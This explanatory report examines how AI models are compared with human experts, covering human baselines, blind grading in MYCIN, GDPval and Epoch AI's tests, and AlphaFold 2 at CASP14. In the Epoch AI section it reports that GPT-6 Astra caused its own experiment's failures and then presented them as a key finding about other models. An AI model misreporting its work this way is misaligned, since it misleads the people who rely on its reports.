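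The estimates for the full benchmark are less reliable. The same method gives 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the human estimates may also be much too high. Epoch AI nevertheless suggested a human baseline of 30% to 50%. The 40.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 that December was above the estimate for an average team and below the estimate for all the teams combined.

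General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which places groups of people on a capability scale alongside AI models, has since listed the 35% as the score of a "Committee of Domain Experts". But not all the contestants were experts, and they did not work as a committee, because the rules forbade teams to consult one another. Forty people working together might have solved more problems, or fewer if they had agreed on wrong answers.

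How demanding *TasteVal*'s best-attempt baseline is depends on the number of attempts. If testers pick n people at random and each performs at their usual level, then on average:

percentile of the best person = 100 × n ÷ (n + 1)

On average, the best of two people is at the 67th percentile, the best of three at the 75th and the best of nine at the 90th. *TasteVal* used the best human attempt at each of its eight tasks as the baseline, and had 24 attempts in total, an average of three per task. Its baseline therefore corresponds roughly to the 75th percentile of specialists like those it recruited, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Choosing the best attempt also favours people who were having a good day. The models didn't have this advantage, because their scores were averages over six runs per task.

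Testers can use the experts' average score to judge whether a model matches a typical expert. The top expert's score is more relevant to someone who could hire the best person available, and a team score is more relevant to work that people normally do in teams. These baselines are not interchangeable, because switching between them can move a model from "below expert" to "above expert".

### Reporting uncertainty

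Many benchmarks don't show how much chance could have affected their results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* describes a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, of which only 16% used statistical tests to compare results. The FrontierMath contest shows why such tests are needed. It had 23 problems, so each was worth more than four percentage points. The model solved five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 42%. Every team's score falls within that range, so the contest could not show whether the model was better or worse than a typical team.

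Confidence intervals can also omit variation between the human experts. *TasteVal* compares how much computing the expert baseline and a model each needed to reach a given result. The experts needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and for variation between the model's runs, but it treats the best human attempts as fixed. Results varied widely from person to person, so another three recruits might have set a higher or lower standard. The uncertainty about whether the model outperforms such specialists is therefore larger than the interval suggests.

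Beating a few experts is also weak evidence of a high percentile. A model at only the 55th percentile would outscore all five people in a randomly chosen baseline about once in 20 tries (0.55⁵ = 5%), so a model that does this could be barely better than the median expert. To show with the same confidence that it is at the 90th percentile or higher, a model would have to beat 29 randomly chosen experts in a row (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%). A model at that level could lose to a few experts, but testers would then need an even larger group to show that it is.

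### The case for small baselines

Few testers can afford 29 experts per task. A human attempt at a *TasteVal* task cost an average of $9,123, including pay and computing, compared with $282 for Claude Opus 5.5. The 24 human attempts cost about $219,000 in total, and 29 attempts at each of the eight tasks would have cost about $2.1 million. GPQA needed only short answers, but with two specialists checking each question, it still cost around $120,000 to produce. Even with enough money, there may be few people in the world with the right speciality and a week to spare.

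McCaslin and colleagues accept cost as a reason to leave out a human baseline if the developer explains it, preferably with an estimate. One alternative is to ask a panel of specialists in advance what score would worry them. Another is to compare the model with other AI models, which is cheap but risky if done routinely. If developers judge each new model only against the last one, small improvements can add up to a dangerous level of ability without any single improvement looking alarming.

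A small baseline is usually better than none, because many uses require only a rough marker. The protein-design testers wanted partly to find out how difficult their tasks were, and 11 people can show whether a task is trivial or nearly impossible. A rough marker is also enough when the gap between the model and the experts is wide. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, 15 points above the higher expert baseline and nearly 27 above the lower one, so it outperforms the specialists who took the test by either measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 71.7%, falls between the two baselines, so whether it outperforms the specialists depends on which baseline is used.

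## How is expert work graded when there is no answer key?

To compare machines with people on work such as treatment plans or legal memos, testers ask experts to grade it. Such work can be good in several ways, and usually only someone who knows the field can tell good from bad. GPQA Diamond needs no expert graders because every question has one correct option. In blind grading, the testers hide who or what produced each piece so that graders cannot favour their own profession or be swayed by the novelty of a machine.

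### Ten patients and ten prescribers

MYCIN, a program written at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which drugs to give for serious infections, using rules drawn from specialists' experience, published cases and hospital records. An early evaluation on blood infections went well, but the results were hard to interpret because the grading was not blind and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each patient. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blind test on meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and reported it in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). The test covered the choice of treatment for infectious meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism, a decision doctors often have to make.

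A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. A written summary of each case gave the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and progress up to the start of treatment. MYCIN and the human prescribers worked from the same summaries, and nobody modified the program for the test.

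The human prescribers were five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. They could consult any reference book and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

The graders were eight specialists from other institutions who had published on managing meningitis. They received each summary with its ten prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. They first wrote down their own prescription, then classed each of the ten as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Writing their own first prevented the other prescriptions from influencing it, but may also have made some graders less tolerant of prescriptions that differed.

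This produced 800 ratings, 80 for each prescriber. The table counts "equivalent" and "acceptable alternative" together as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable (out of 80) | Cases where most graders accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
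| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating of the ten prescribers, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5%. The faculty were a demanding comparison group because three of them had published enough on meningitis to qualify as graders. But MYCIN led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, which could easily be chance. The ten prescribers' scores differed by more than chance would explain, but the student's score alone accounts for about half of the variation. The results are good evidence that MYCIN matched the faculty on these cases, but weak evidence that it was better.

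Yu and colleagues used only ten cases because each grader had to work through every case and assess 100 prescriptions. Someone else had also already examined the patients and written up the findings, so the test left out a large part of a doctor's skill.

### What the graders disagreed about

The outside specialists rejected 44.5% of what the Stanford specialists prescribed, so the machine's score of 65% is better than it looks. When experts disagree this much, nobody can score close to 100%, and a machine's score means little without human scores from the same graders.

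Some of the rejections reflected differences in treatment policy. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin, as did four of the eight graders. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as not acceptable. This was one of the three cases in which a majority did not accept MYCIN's recommendation. In another case, most graders agreed with MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs, but two rejected it. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty of the cases. In six of the ten, no organism was visible in the smear of spinal fluid, so doctors had to rely on other clinical evidence.

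The last column of the table uses stricter evidence. Once the laboratory had identified each organism, the drugs could be checked against it. MYCIN, three faculty members and the doctors who had treated the patients all passed in all ten cases, so this check could not rank them. It also rewards prescribing more drugs than necessary. The treating doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs can cause side effects and further infections, which a specialist can weigh but the laboratory check does not measure. Similarly, code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project.

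### GDPval and the win-or-tie rate

OpenAI applied blind grading to a much wider range of work in GDPval, the benchmark behind its expert-level claim for GPT-5.2. GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including nursing, law and mechanical engineering, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the result might be a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides. A professional also completed each task. For a public set of 220 tasks, other members of the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which.

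MYCIN's graders judged whether a treatment was acceptable, but GDPval's graders judge which of two pieces of work is better. Comparing two pieces is often easier, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. Blinding is also harder in GDPval because a report can't be put into a standard format as easily as a prescription can. Its layout and phrasing reflect its author's habits, and a grader who uses chatbots may recognise a chatbot's style.

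Two human graders of the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time, according to OpenAI. Graders who tossed a coin to pick a winner would agree about half the time. A simple model shows what this level of agreement does to the scores. Suppose one piece really is better, and each grader picks the wrong one with probability e, independently of the other grader. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

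(1 − e)² + e² = 0.71, which gives e ≈ 0.18

On these assumptions, a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win 18%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real graders can also declare a tie and some of their disagreement is about taste. But it suggests that under this kind of grading, a very good model's win rate could stop rising well below 100%.

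When GDPval came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GDPval-AA, a separate measure, gives models ratings like those in chess, based on comparisons between models' work that an AI model judges. These ratings don't directly measure how a model compares with professionals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026), that model scored 1932 on GDPval-AA, the highest result at the time.

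OpenAI's measure, the share of comparisons a model wins or ties, is easy to misread because a model can score above 50% without being as good as the professionals. If about 21% of comparisons are ties, as they were for GPT-5.2, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win 39.5% and lose 39.5%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60.5%. GPT-5.2 scored above that level too, and it won 63% of the comparisons that had a winner.

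The win-or-tie rate also gives every loss the same weight, whether the model's slides were a little cluttered or it made an error that would cost a client money. Employers care about the difference, since a worker who is usually slightly better than a colleague but occasionally makes a ruinous mistake may not be worth hiring.

The result depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI affects different parts of the economy so unevenly. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. Their selection is better for tracking the most advanced models, while GDPval's is better for estimating how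 much ordinary office work a model could do.

AI models score much lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. The index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success if it is at least as good, a rule close to GDPval's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, the highest rate so far, and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, though GPT-5.5 is newer than the model that won or tied 83% of its GDPval comparisons. The gap is probably due to the work itself, since many of the freelance projects call for finished drawings, animations or audio, which language models handle less well than documents.

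### Grading the graders

When graders disagree, reputation is a poor guide to which of them to trust, as the Australian and New Zealand workshops showed. Without an answer key, nobody can count their mistakes either. In *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003), the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that needs neither reputation nor an answer key. A good judge should give different scores to cases that differ, and similar scores to the same case when it comes up again.

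Weiss–Shanteau ratio = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much the judge's average score varies from one case to another. Inconsistency is how much the judge's scores vary when the case is the same. For n cases that a judge scores r times each:

discrimination = r × sum of (case average − overall average)² ÷ (n − 1)

inconsistency = sum of (score − case average)² ÷ (n × (r − 1))

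Suppose two graders each score three reports from 0 to 10, then score them again a month later without recognising them.

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 2, 4 | 5, 7 | 8, 10 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Grader B | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 6, 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Grader A's averages are 3, 6 and 9, and the overall average is 6. Discrimination is therefore 2 × (9 + 0 + 9) ÷ 2 = 18. Each of the six scores is one point from its report's average, so inconsistency is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. Grader B is just as consistent but barely separates the reports. A grader who scored at random would typically have a ratio of around 1, so B's scores contain little information about the reports.

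The ratio can identify a bad judge but cannot prove that a judge is good. A grader who scored every report by its length would have an excellent ratio, because the scores would be very consistent and would clearly separate the reports. The ratio also works badly for comparing people with some machines. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input has an inconsistency of zero, so its ratio is infinite if it distinguishes between cases at all. Language models' answers usually vary between attempts, so the ratio is at least meaningful for them.

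MYCIN's graders rated each prescription only once, so there is no way to know how many of their rejections they would have reversed a month later. Hiding a few repeated prescriptions among the hundred would have helped to show this with little extra work.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

An employer usually wants to know whether a piece of work is good enough to use, and comparing it with one other person's work does not establish that. Epoch AI tested whether models' work was good enough directly, by giving them its own staff's tasks and grading the results by the standard it expects of employees.

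Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. The models received roughly the background a new employee would get, and each had its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

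*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI models' work with a rubric, a list of requirements that the work should meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. On every task, Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

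A month later, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) covered six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. But Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on the GDPx benchmark. The order of the top two models evidently depends on the kind of work and how testers grade it.

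The models came closest in research on data centres, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor. They did worse at other research, where Hong found that they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about any benchmark that uses AI judges.

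One failure from the October round shows why such work needs an expert grader. In a small pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who did not check the set-up might have believed it. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a similar pattern on another test. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Claude Fable 5 led that test but fully solved only 3% of the tasks.

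When a task has many requirements, a model can earn a high partial score and still usually miss at least one of them. If a model had a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements, its average rubric score would be 95%, but it would meet all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). An employer may therefore still need to check the work of a model with a high rubric score.

Epoch AI's results may understate what models can do for it. The group dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Dropping the task keeps the test informative, but "none met the standard" then applies only to the tasks that remain. A standard for acceptable work also differs from a measured human baseline. Stanford's specialists, for example, would have scored very poorly if all eight graders had needed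 to accept every prescription.

### Do expert claims follow the answer keys?

The October models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see this as part of a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by AI agents.

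METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found a similar weakness in November 2026. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The report's explanation is that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This is easiest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result automatically.

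Benjamin Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people misread such results by confusing AI being worse at a task with AI not improving quickly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. In his view, verifiability is a matter of degree, the usual training methods still work when checking takes longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He allows that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

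The results from human graders partly support both sides. Models are clearly weaker at open-ended work today. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 15.8% since the benchmark came out, and GDPval scores rose by 35 points in about six months, so models have also improved at tasks without an answer key. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because scores on different tests are not in the same units, and a test on which models already score 97% leaves almost no room for improvement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly, which should at least show how fast models are improving at open-ended work.

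Claims of expert performance cluster where answers are easy to check. In the Levels of AGI grid, all the systems in the top two rows play board games or predict protein structures, so their results can be checked against a final position or a laboratory measurement. The image generators in the Expert row have no such check, and the argument for DALL-E 2's placement is among the weakest in the grid. Many of the later claims about programming also rest on something a computer can measure, such as clock cycles or leaderboard rank. GDPval is the main recent exception to this pattern.

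Part of the reason is that these claims take less work to support. A computer can run a program's tests in minutes, while the MYCIN evaluation took eight specialists and 800 ratings to cover ten patients. Some systems may therefore be at expert level in work that nobody has graded. But missing grades don't explain the results from Epoch AI and METR, where people graded the work and found that it fell short. Expert performance is also possible without an answer key. MYCIN matched specialists on a question they disagreed on, using rules that people had written from clinical experience.

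## Did AlphaFold outperform human experts?

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 version of the system, owes its reputation mainly to the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a blind contest held every two years since 1994. It won the 2020 round, CASP14, by a very wide margin. The win is harder to interpret as a comparison with human experts, because the losing teams were specialists who also relied on software, and the correct answers came from laboratory measurements.

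### How CASP works

A test of this kind works only if the predictors have not seen the answers. In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress with methods that then did poorly in practice. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain that some of these successes may have been "postdictions" of structures the researchers already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP to prevent this.

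The organisers of CASP ask laboratories for proteins whose structures are nearly solved, or solved but unpublished, and release only the amino acid sequences. Anyone may enter, and entrants submit up to five predicted structures for each protein. Independent assessors then compare these with the measured structure. They see group numbers instead of names, and may not compete in the part of the contest they judge. The 2020 round attracted 97 research groups from 19 countries and used 52 proteins and protein complexes, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). The organisers divided larger proteins into domains, which are sections that fold more or less independently, and most of the published scores are for single domains.

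Entrants compete in one of two classes. A server is a program that receives each sequence automatically and must return its predictions within 72 hours, without human help. A human group typically has three weeks, and its members may intervene wherever they like but don't have to. For example, they may decide where to split a protein into domains or choose which model to submit (Kwon, Won and colleagues, 2021, *Assessment of protein model structure accuracy estimation in CASP14*). Human groups can also study the servers' predictions, which CASP publishes soon after the servers' deadline. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, say that the extra time and information often put human groups ahead of servers with similar algorithms.

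### Scoring a predicted shape

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and calculates the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its measured position. The score is the average of the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 ångströms apart.

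GDT_TS = (% within 1 Å + % within 2 Å + % within 4 Å + % within 8 Å) ÷ 4

Suppose a prediction puts 70% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8. Its score is (70 + 85 + 95 + 100) ÷ 4 = 87.5. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues describe predictions that score around 20 as largely random and those that score around 50 as having the right overall shape. Above 80, more and more of the details are correct.

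GDT_TS lowers a prediction's score by the same amount whether an amino acid is 9 or 50 ångströms out of place, so one badly placed loose end of the chain cannot ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction. But it ignores the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another and often carry out the protein's chemistry.

The TM-score also measures overall similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it uses a smooth curve instead of four cut-offs:

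TM-score = (1 ÷ L) × sum of 1 ÷ (1 + (d ÷ d₀)²)

Here L is the number of amino acids in the protein, and d is the distance between an amino acid's predicted and measured positions. The sum runs over the amino acids in the prediction, with the two structures aligned to give the highest score. The distance d₀ grows with the length of the protein so that scores are comparable across lengths, and is about 4.6 ångströms for a protein of 150 amino acids. An amino acid exactly in place contributes 1 to the sum, and one that is off by d₀ contributes a half. Pearce and Zhang treat a TM-score above 0.5 as the right overall fold, and one above 0.914 as comparable to a laboratory structure of low to medium resolution.

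A z-score compares an entrant with the rest of the field:

z-score = (entrant's GDT_TS − average GDT_TS) ÷ standard deviation

If the average for a domain is 60 and the standard deviation is 12, a score of 84 gives a z-score of 2. CASP ranks entrants by adding their z-scores over all domains, after adjusting for very poor predictions so that these do not distort the totals.

### AlphaFold 2's results in 2020

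AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's own account, reports that its best submission scored above 90 on 58 of 92 domains and above 70 on 87. *Protein Structure Prediction* (Huang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) gives average TM-scores for AlphaFold 2 and several other leading entrants. Targets range from the easiest, which have close relatives with known structures that a program can use as templates, to the hardest, which have no detectable relatives of this kind.

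| Entrant | Class | All 87 targets | 22 easiest | 23 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Human group | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| BAKER | Human group | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| FEIG-R2 | Human group | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Zhang-Server | Server | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

AlphaFold 2 did about as well on the hardest targets as the other leading entrants did on the easiest. Its GDT_TS was usually above 80 on the hardest targets, where the next best prediction was below 60. Other groups had a higher GDT_TS on only four of the contest's 96 scored units.

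The official ranking, CASP's *TS Analysis*, gives AlphaFold 2 a summed z-score of 244 and the runner-up, BAKER, 92. These totals count every below-average prediction as zero. If below-average predictions count against an entrant, BAKER's total falls to 91 but AlphaFold 2's stays the same, so AlphaFold 2 was not below average on any of the 92 domains. Because a z-score depends on who else enters, the totals do not mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.6 times as accurate as BAKER.

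The scores for single domains also overstate every entrant's accuracy somewhat, because a program can get each part of a protein right and still arrange the parts wrongly. For one protein with three domains, AlphaFold 2 had TM-scores of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.98 on the separate domains but only 0.69 on the whole. Pearce and Zhang found the same pattern, usually milder, across 12 proteins with several domains, with an average of 0.91 for the domains and 0.82 for the complete proteins.

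### The test on target T1100

Some assessors wondered whether such good results were genuine. In August 2020 the organisers and assessors met online to discuss the predictions of an entrant they knew only as group 427. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

Lupas and colleagues had a protein that could help settle the matter, a membrane receptor from the single-celled organism *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*. They had recorded how its crystals scattered X-rays, but for almost a decade they had been unable to work out its structure. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. To calculate a structure, researchers need both the strength of the scattered waves and their phase, meaning how the peaks of one wave line up with those of another, but X-ray detectors record only the strength. Researchers can estimate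 the missing phases from a model that is already close to the true structure, a method known as molecular replacement.

The protein became target T1100. Group 427, which turned out to be AlphaFold 2, submitted a model accurate enough for the laboratory to solve the structure readily. Its GDT_TS was about 80, while the next best groups scored about 55. Lupas and colleagues judged the other models poor starting points because too many of their local details differed from the real structure. McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022), in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, instead report that several submitted models worked, including AlphaFold 2's. The test is therefore stronger evidence that there was no cheating than that only AlphaFold 2 could have helped.

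McCoy and colleagues also tried AlphaFold 2's models on the X-ray data for 34 crystal structures connected with the contest. The models were good enough to solve 31 of them and parts of two more. The remaining protein was a simple coil, which was solved with a generic helix that software can generate without any prediction.

Twelve of the 20 highest-ranked entries for T1100 were the prediction made by tFold, a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent. Other groups submitted eleven of these, a few with small adjustments, so many of the specialists competing against AlphaFold 2 on this protein contributed little beyond choosing which program to trust.

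### Who lost to AlphaFold 2?

The losing teams included many of the world's leading specialists in structure prediction, but the contest compared their methods more than their personal skill. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) noted in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that automatic servers were already closing in on human groups in the 2006 round. By 2020, the best server in Huang and colleagues' comparison scored only 0.04 below the best human group other than AlphaFold 2, and slightly above that group on the easiest targets. Human involvement may still have helped some teams. The laboratory behind BAKER also entered a server, which averaged 0.64 while its human group averaged 0.74, though part of that gap may come from differences in the software.

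AlphaFold 2 also competed in the human class. DeepMind's researchers took weekly turns running the system and checking its predictions. They submitted most of these unchanged but intervened when something looked wrong. The system poorly predicted the structure of a very large protein with 2,180 amino acids, leaving one part almost completely unfolded, so the team predicted several sections separately and gave the results back to the system as templates for the whole. For a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the first search found only 19 related sequences. The team searched more databases, tried several versions of the model, and checked the results against published evidence about the protein's structure.

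Interventions of this kind on three targets raised AlphaFold 2's average GDT_TS across all the domains by 1.14 points, to 88.0, so human judgement accounted for only a little of its success. When Jumper and colleagues reran every target on the fully automatic system they had by the end of the contest, it performed about as well as their submissions. The rerun was not a blind test, because they had improved the system partly in response to problems with those same proteins.

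The people who designed the system mattered most. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit DeepMind with unparalleled expertise in deep learning and in training large neural networks, and with a bigger team than a typical academic group. They add that the other entrants together probably had far more people and computing power, but these were split among many competing groups. In this sense, CASP14 was a contest between teams of experts, which DeepMind won with the best program.

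Nobody knows how well people would predict protein structures without computers, because CASP has no such category. The closest example is from 1969, when researchers modelled a cow's milk protein by hand. They lined up its sequence with that of a similar protein from hen's eggs, whose structure was known, built a wire model of the egg protein, and altered it to fit. CASP's hardest targets have no similar protein to copy, so a person working on them by hand would presumably score little better than chance. Lupas and colleagues suspect that the problem was too hard for the human mind, and that AlphaFold 2 succeeded partly because its training left less room for human bias.

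### Comparison with laboratory measurement

Structural biologists who measure proteins are also experts, and CASP judges predictions against their results. It needs these measurements because specialists' tools cannot reliably recognise the best prediction without them. In a separate exercise in 2020, the CASP community modelled ten proteins from the Covid-19 virus whose structures were unknown, and used programs that estimate accuracy to choose among the models. Laboratories later measured two of the structures. Models from an earlier version of AlphaFold were by far the most accurate, but only one of the programs had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein.

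The measured structures are not perfect, so even an ideal prediction would rarely score 100. Kryshtafovych and colleagues treat a GDT_TS above 90 as competitive with experiment, because the best predictions for easy targets in earlier rounds had levelled off at about that score. Around two-thirds of the targets in 2020 reached it. Lupas and colleagues use a higher threshold of 95 as a general guide. AlphaFold 2's median falls below 95, although they too describe it as being in the range of experimental structures. The claim that AlphaFold 2 matched laboratory accuracy therefore depends somewhat on the threshold, and it applies to most of the domains, not all.

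Scoring a prediction against a laboratory structure cannot show that the prediction is more accurate, because any difference between the two counts as an error in the prediction. Other evidence can sometimes show which is right. Three of the structures in CASP14 came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* (2022) reports how well the AlphaFold 2 models and the laboratory structures fitted the original NMR data. For two of the proteins, AlphaFold 2's model fitted at least as well as the laboratory structure. When researchers reanalysed one of these two with the help of the AlphaFold model, their revised structure closely matched the model (GDT_TS of 89). For the third protein, which moves a great deal, the laboratory structure fitted better.

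Crystal structures can also be misleading, because the packed molecules may push one another out of their natural shape. One assessor looked at 105 amino acids in regions where the best predictions disagreed with the measured structure. Of these, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the predictions for these regions are probably nearer to the protein's shape in a living cell.

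AlphaFold 2 also had clear failures. It scored only about 50 on part of a flagellum, the tail that some bacteria swim with, because it attached a long section at the wrong angle. Many copies of this protein interlock in the flagellum and affect one another's shape, and the entrants were not told how the copies fitted together. Measuring the whole assembly in a laboratory provides information that no sequence supplies directly. Another protein switches between two shapes, and the measured shape depended on a molecule bound inside it. The AlphaFold team could not know which shape the laboratory had captured, so it submitted both.

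### Superhuman, expert or neither?

"Levels of AGI" rates AlphaFold as Superhuman, its top level, which requires a system to outperform every human. The CASP14 results support this rating if AlphaFold's average results are compared with those of specialist teams. This was a demanding test because the teams had powerful software and weeks to use it.

The weakness of this argument is that the rating depends on which tools the humans have. The first version of AlphaFold won the 2018 round, and by 2020 other groups' servers performed at about the level of the best 2018 entries. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, and specialists could then run it themselves and add their own corrections, as DeepMind's team had done. A program can hardly be better than every human if the humans are allowed to use it. Comparing it with people who have no computer avoids this problem, but sets the bar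 so low that several of the servers that lost to AlphaFold 2 would probably count as superhuman too.

"Expert" is a safer description. AlphaFold 2 is well above that level's 90th-percentile threshold, having finished ahead of the other 145 entries in the official ranking:

percentile = 100 × 145 ÷ 146 = 99.3

The percentile is rough, since some laboratories entered several programs and some entries attempted only a few domains. It also treats teams and their software as individual people. And it doesn't measure the size of the lead, so AlphaFold 2 would have had the same 99.3 if it had barely beaten BAKER. Calling AlphaFold 2 an expert is accurate for its predictions but leaves out what was remarkable about them. The word may also suggest that it has the wider abilities of a structural biologist.

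The third option is to drop the human comparison and describe AlphaFold 2 by its accuracy, as one would describe an X-ray detector. Saying that AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 on single domains, with lower accuracy on some complete proteins, is more useful to a biologist than either label, and it stays true when better programs appear. However, this description omits that specialists had worked on the problem for half a century and that none of them came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2020. To convey that, it is clearer to say that AlphaFold 2 outperformed every other team in the contest than to call it superhuman.

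A biologist studying a single protein also needs to know how far to trust the prediction for that protein. AlphaFold 2 estimates the error at each position in the chain, and in CASP14 these estimates scored an average of 0.91 out of 1 for accuracy. Some of the less accurate estimates were for proteins whose laboratory structures were in doubt.

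## How far does AlphaFold's level extend within structural biology?

AlphaFold 2's results in the 2020 CASP contest were for single proteins. Structural biologists also need to know how proteins fit together, how drugs attach to them and what shapes RNA takes. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, predicts all three, and CASP16, held the same year, tested each separately. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 research groups took part in CASP16 and that its 101 targets came from laboratories in 15 countries.

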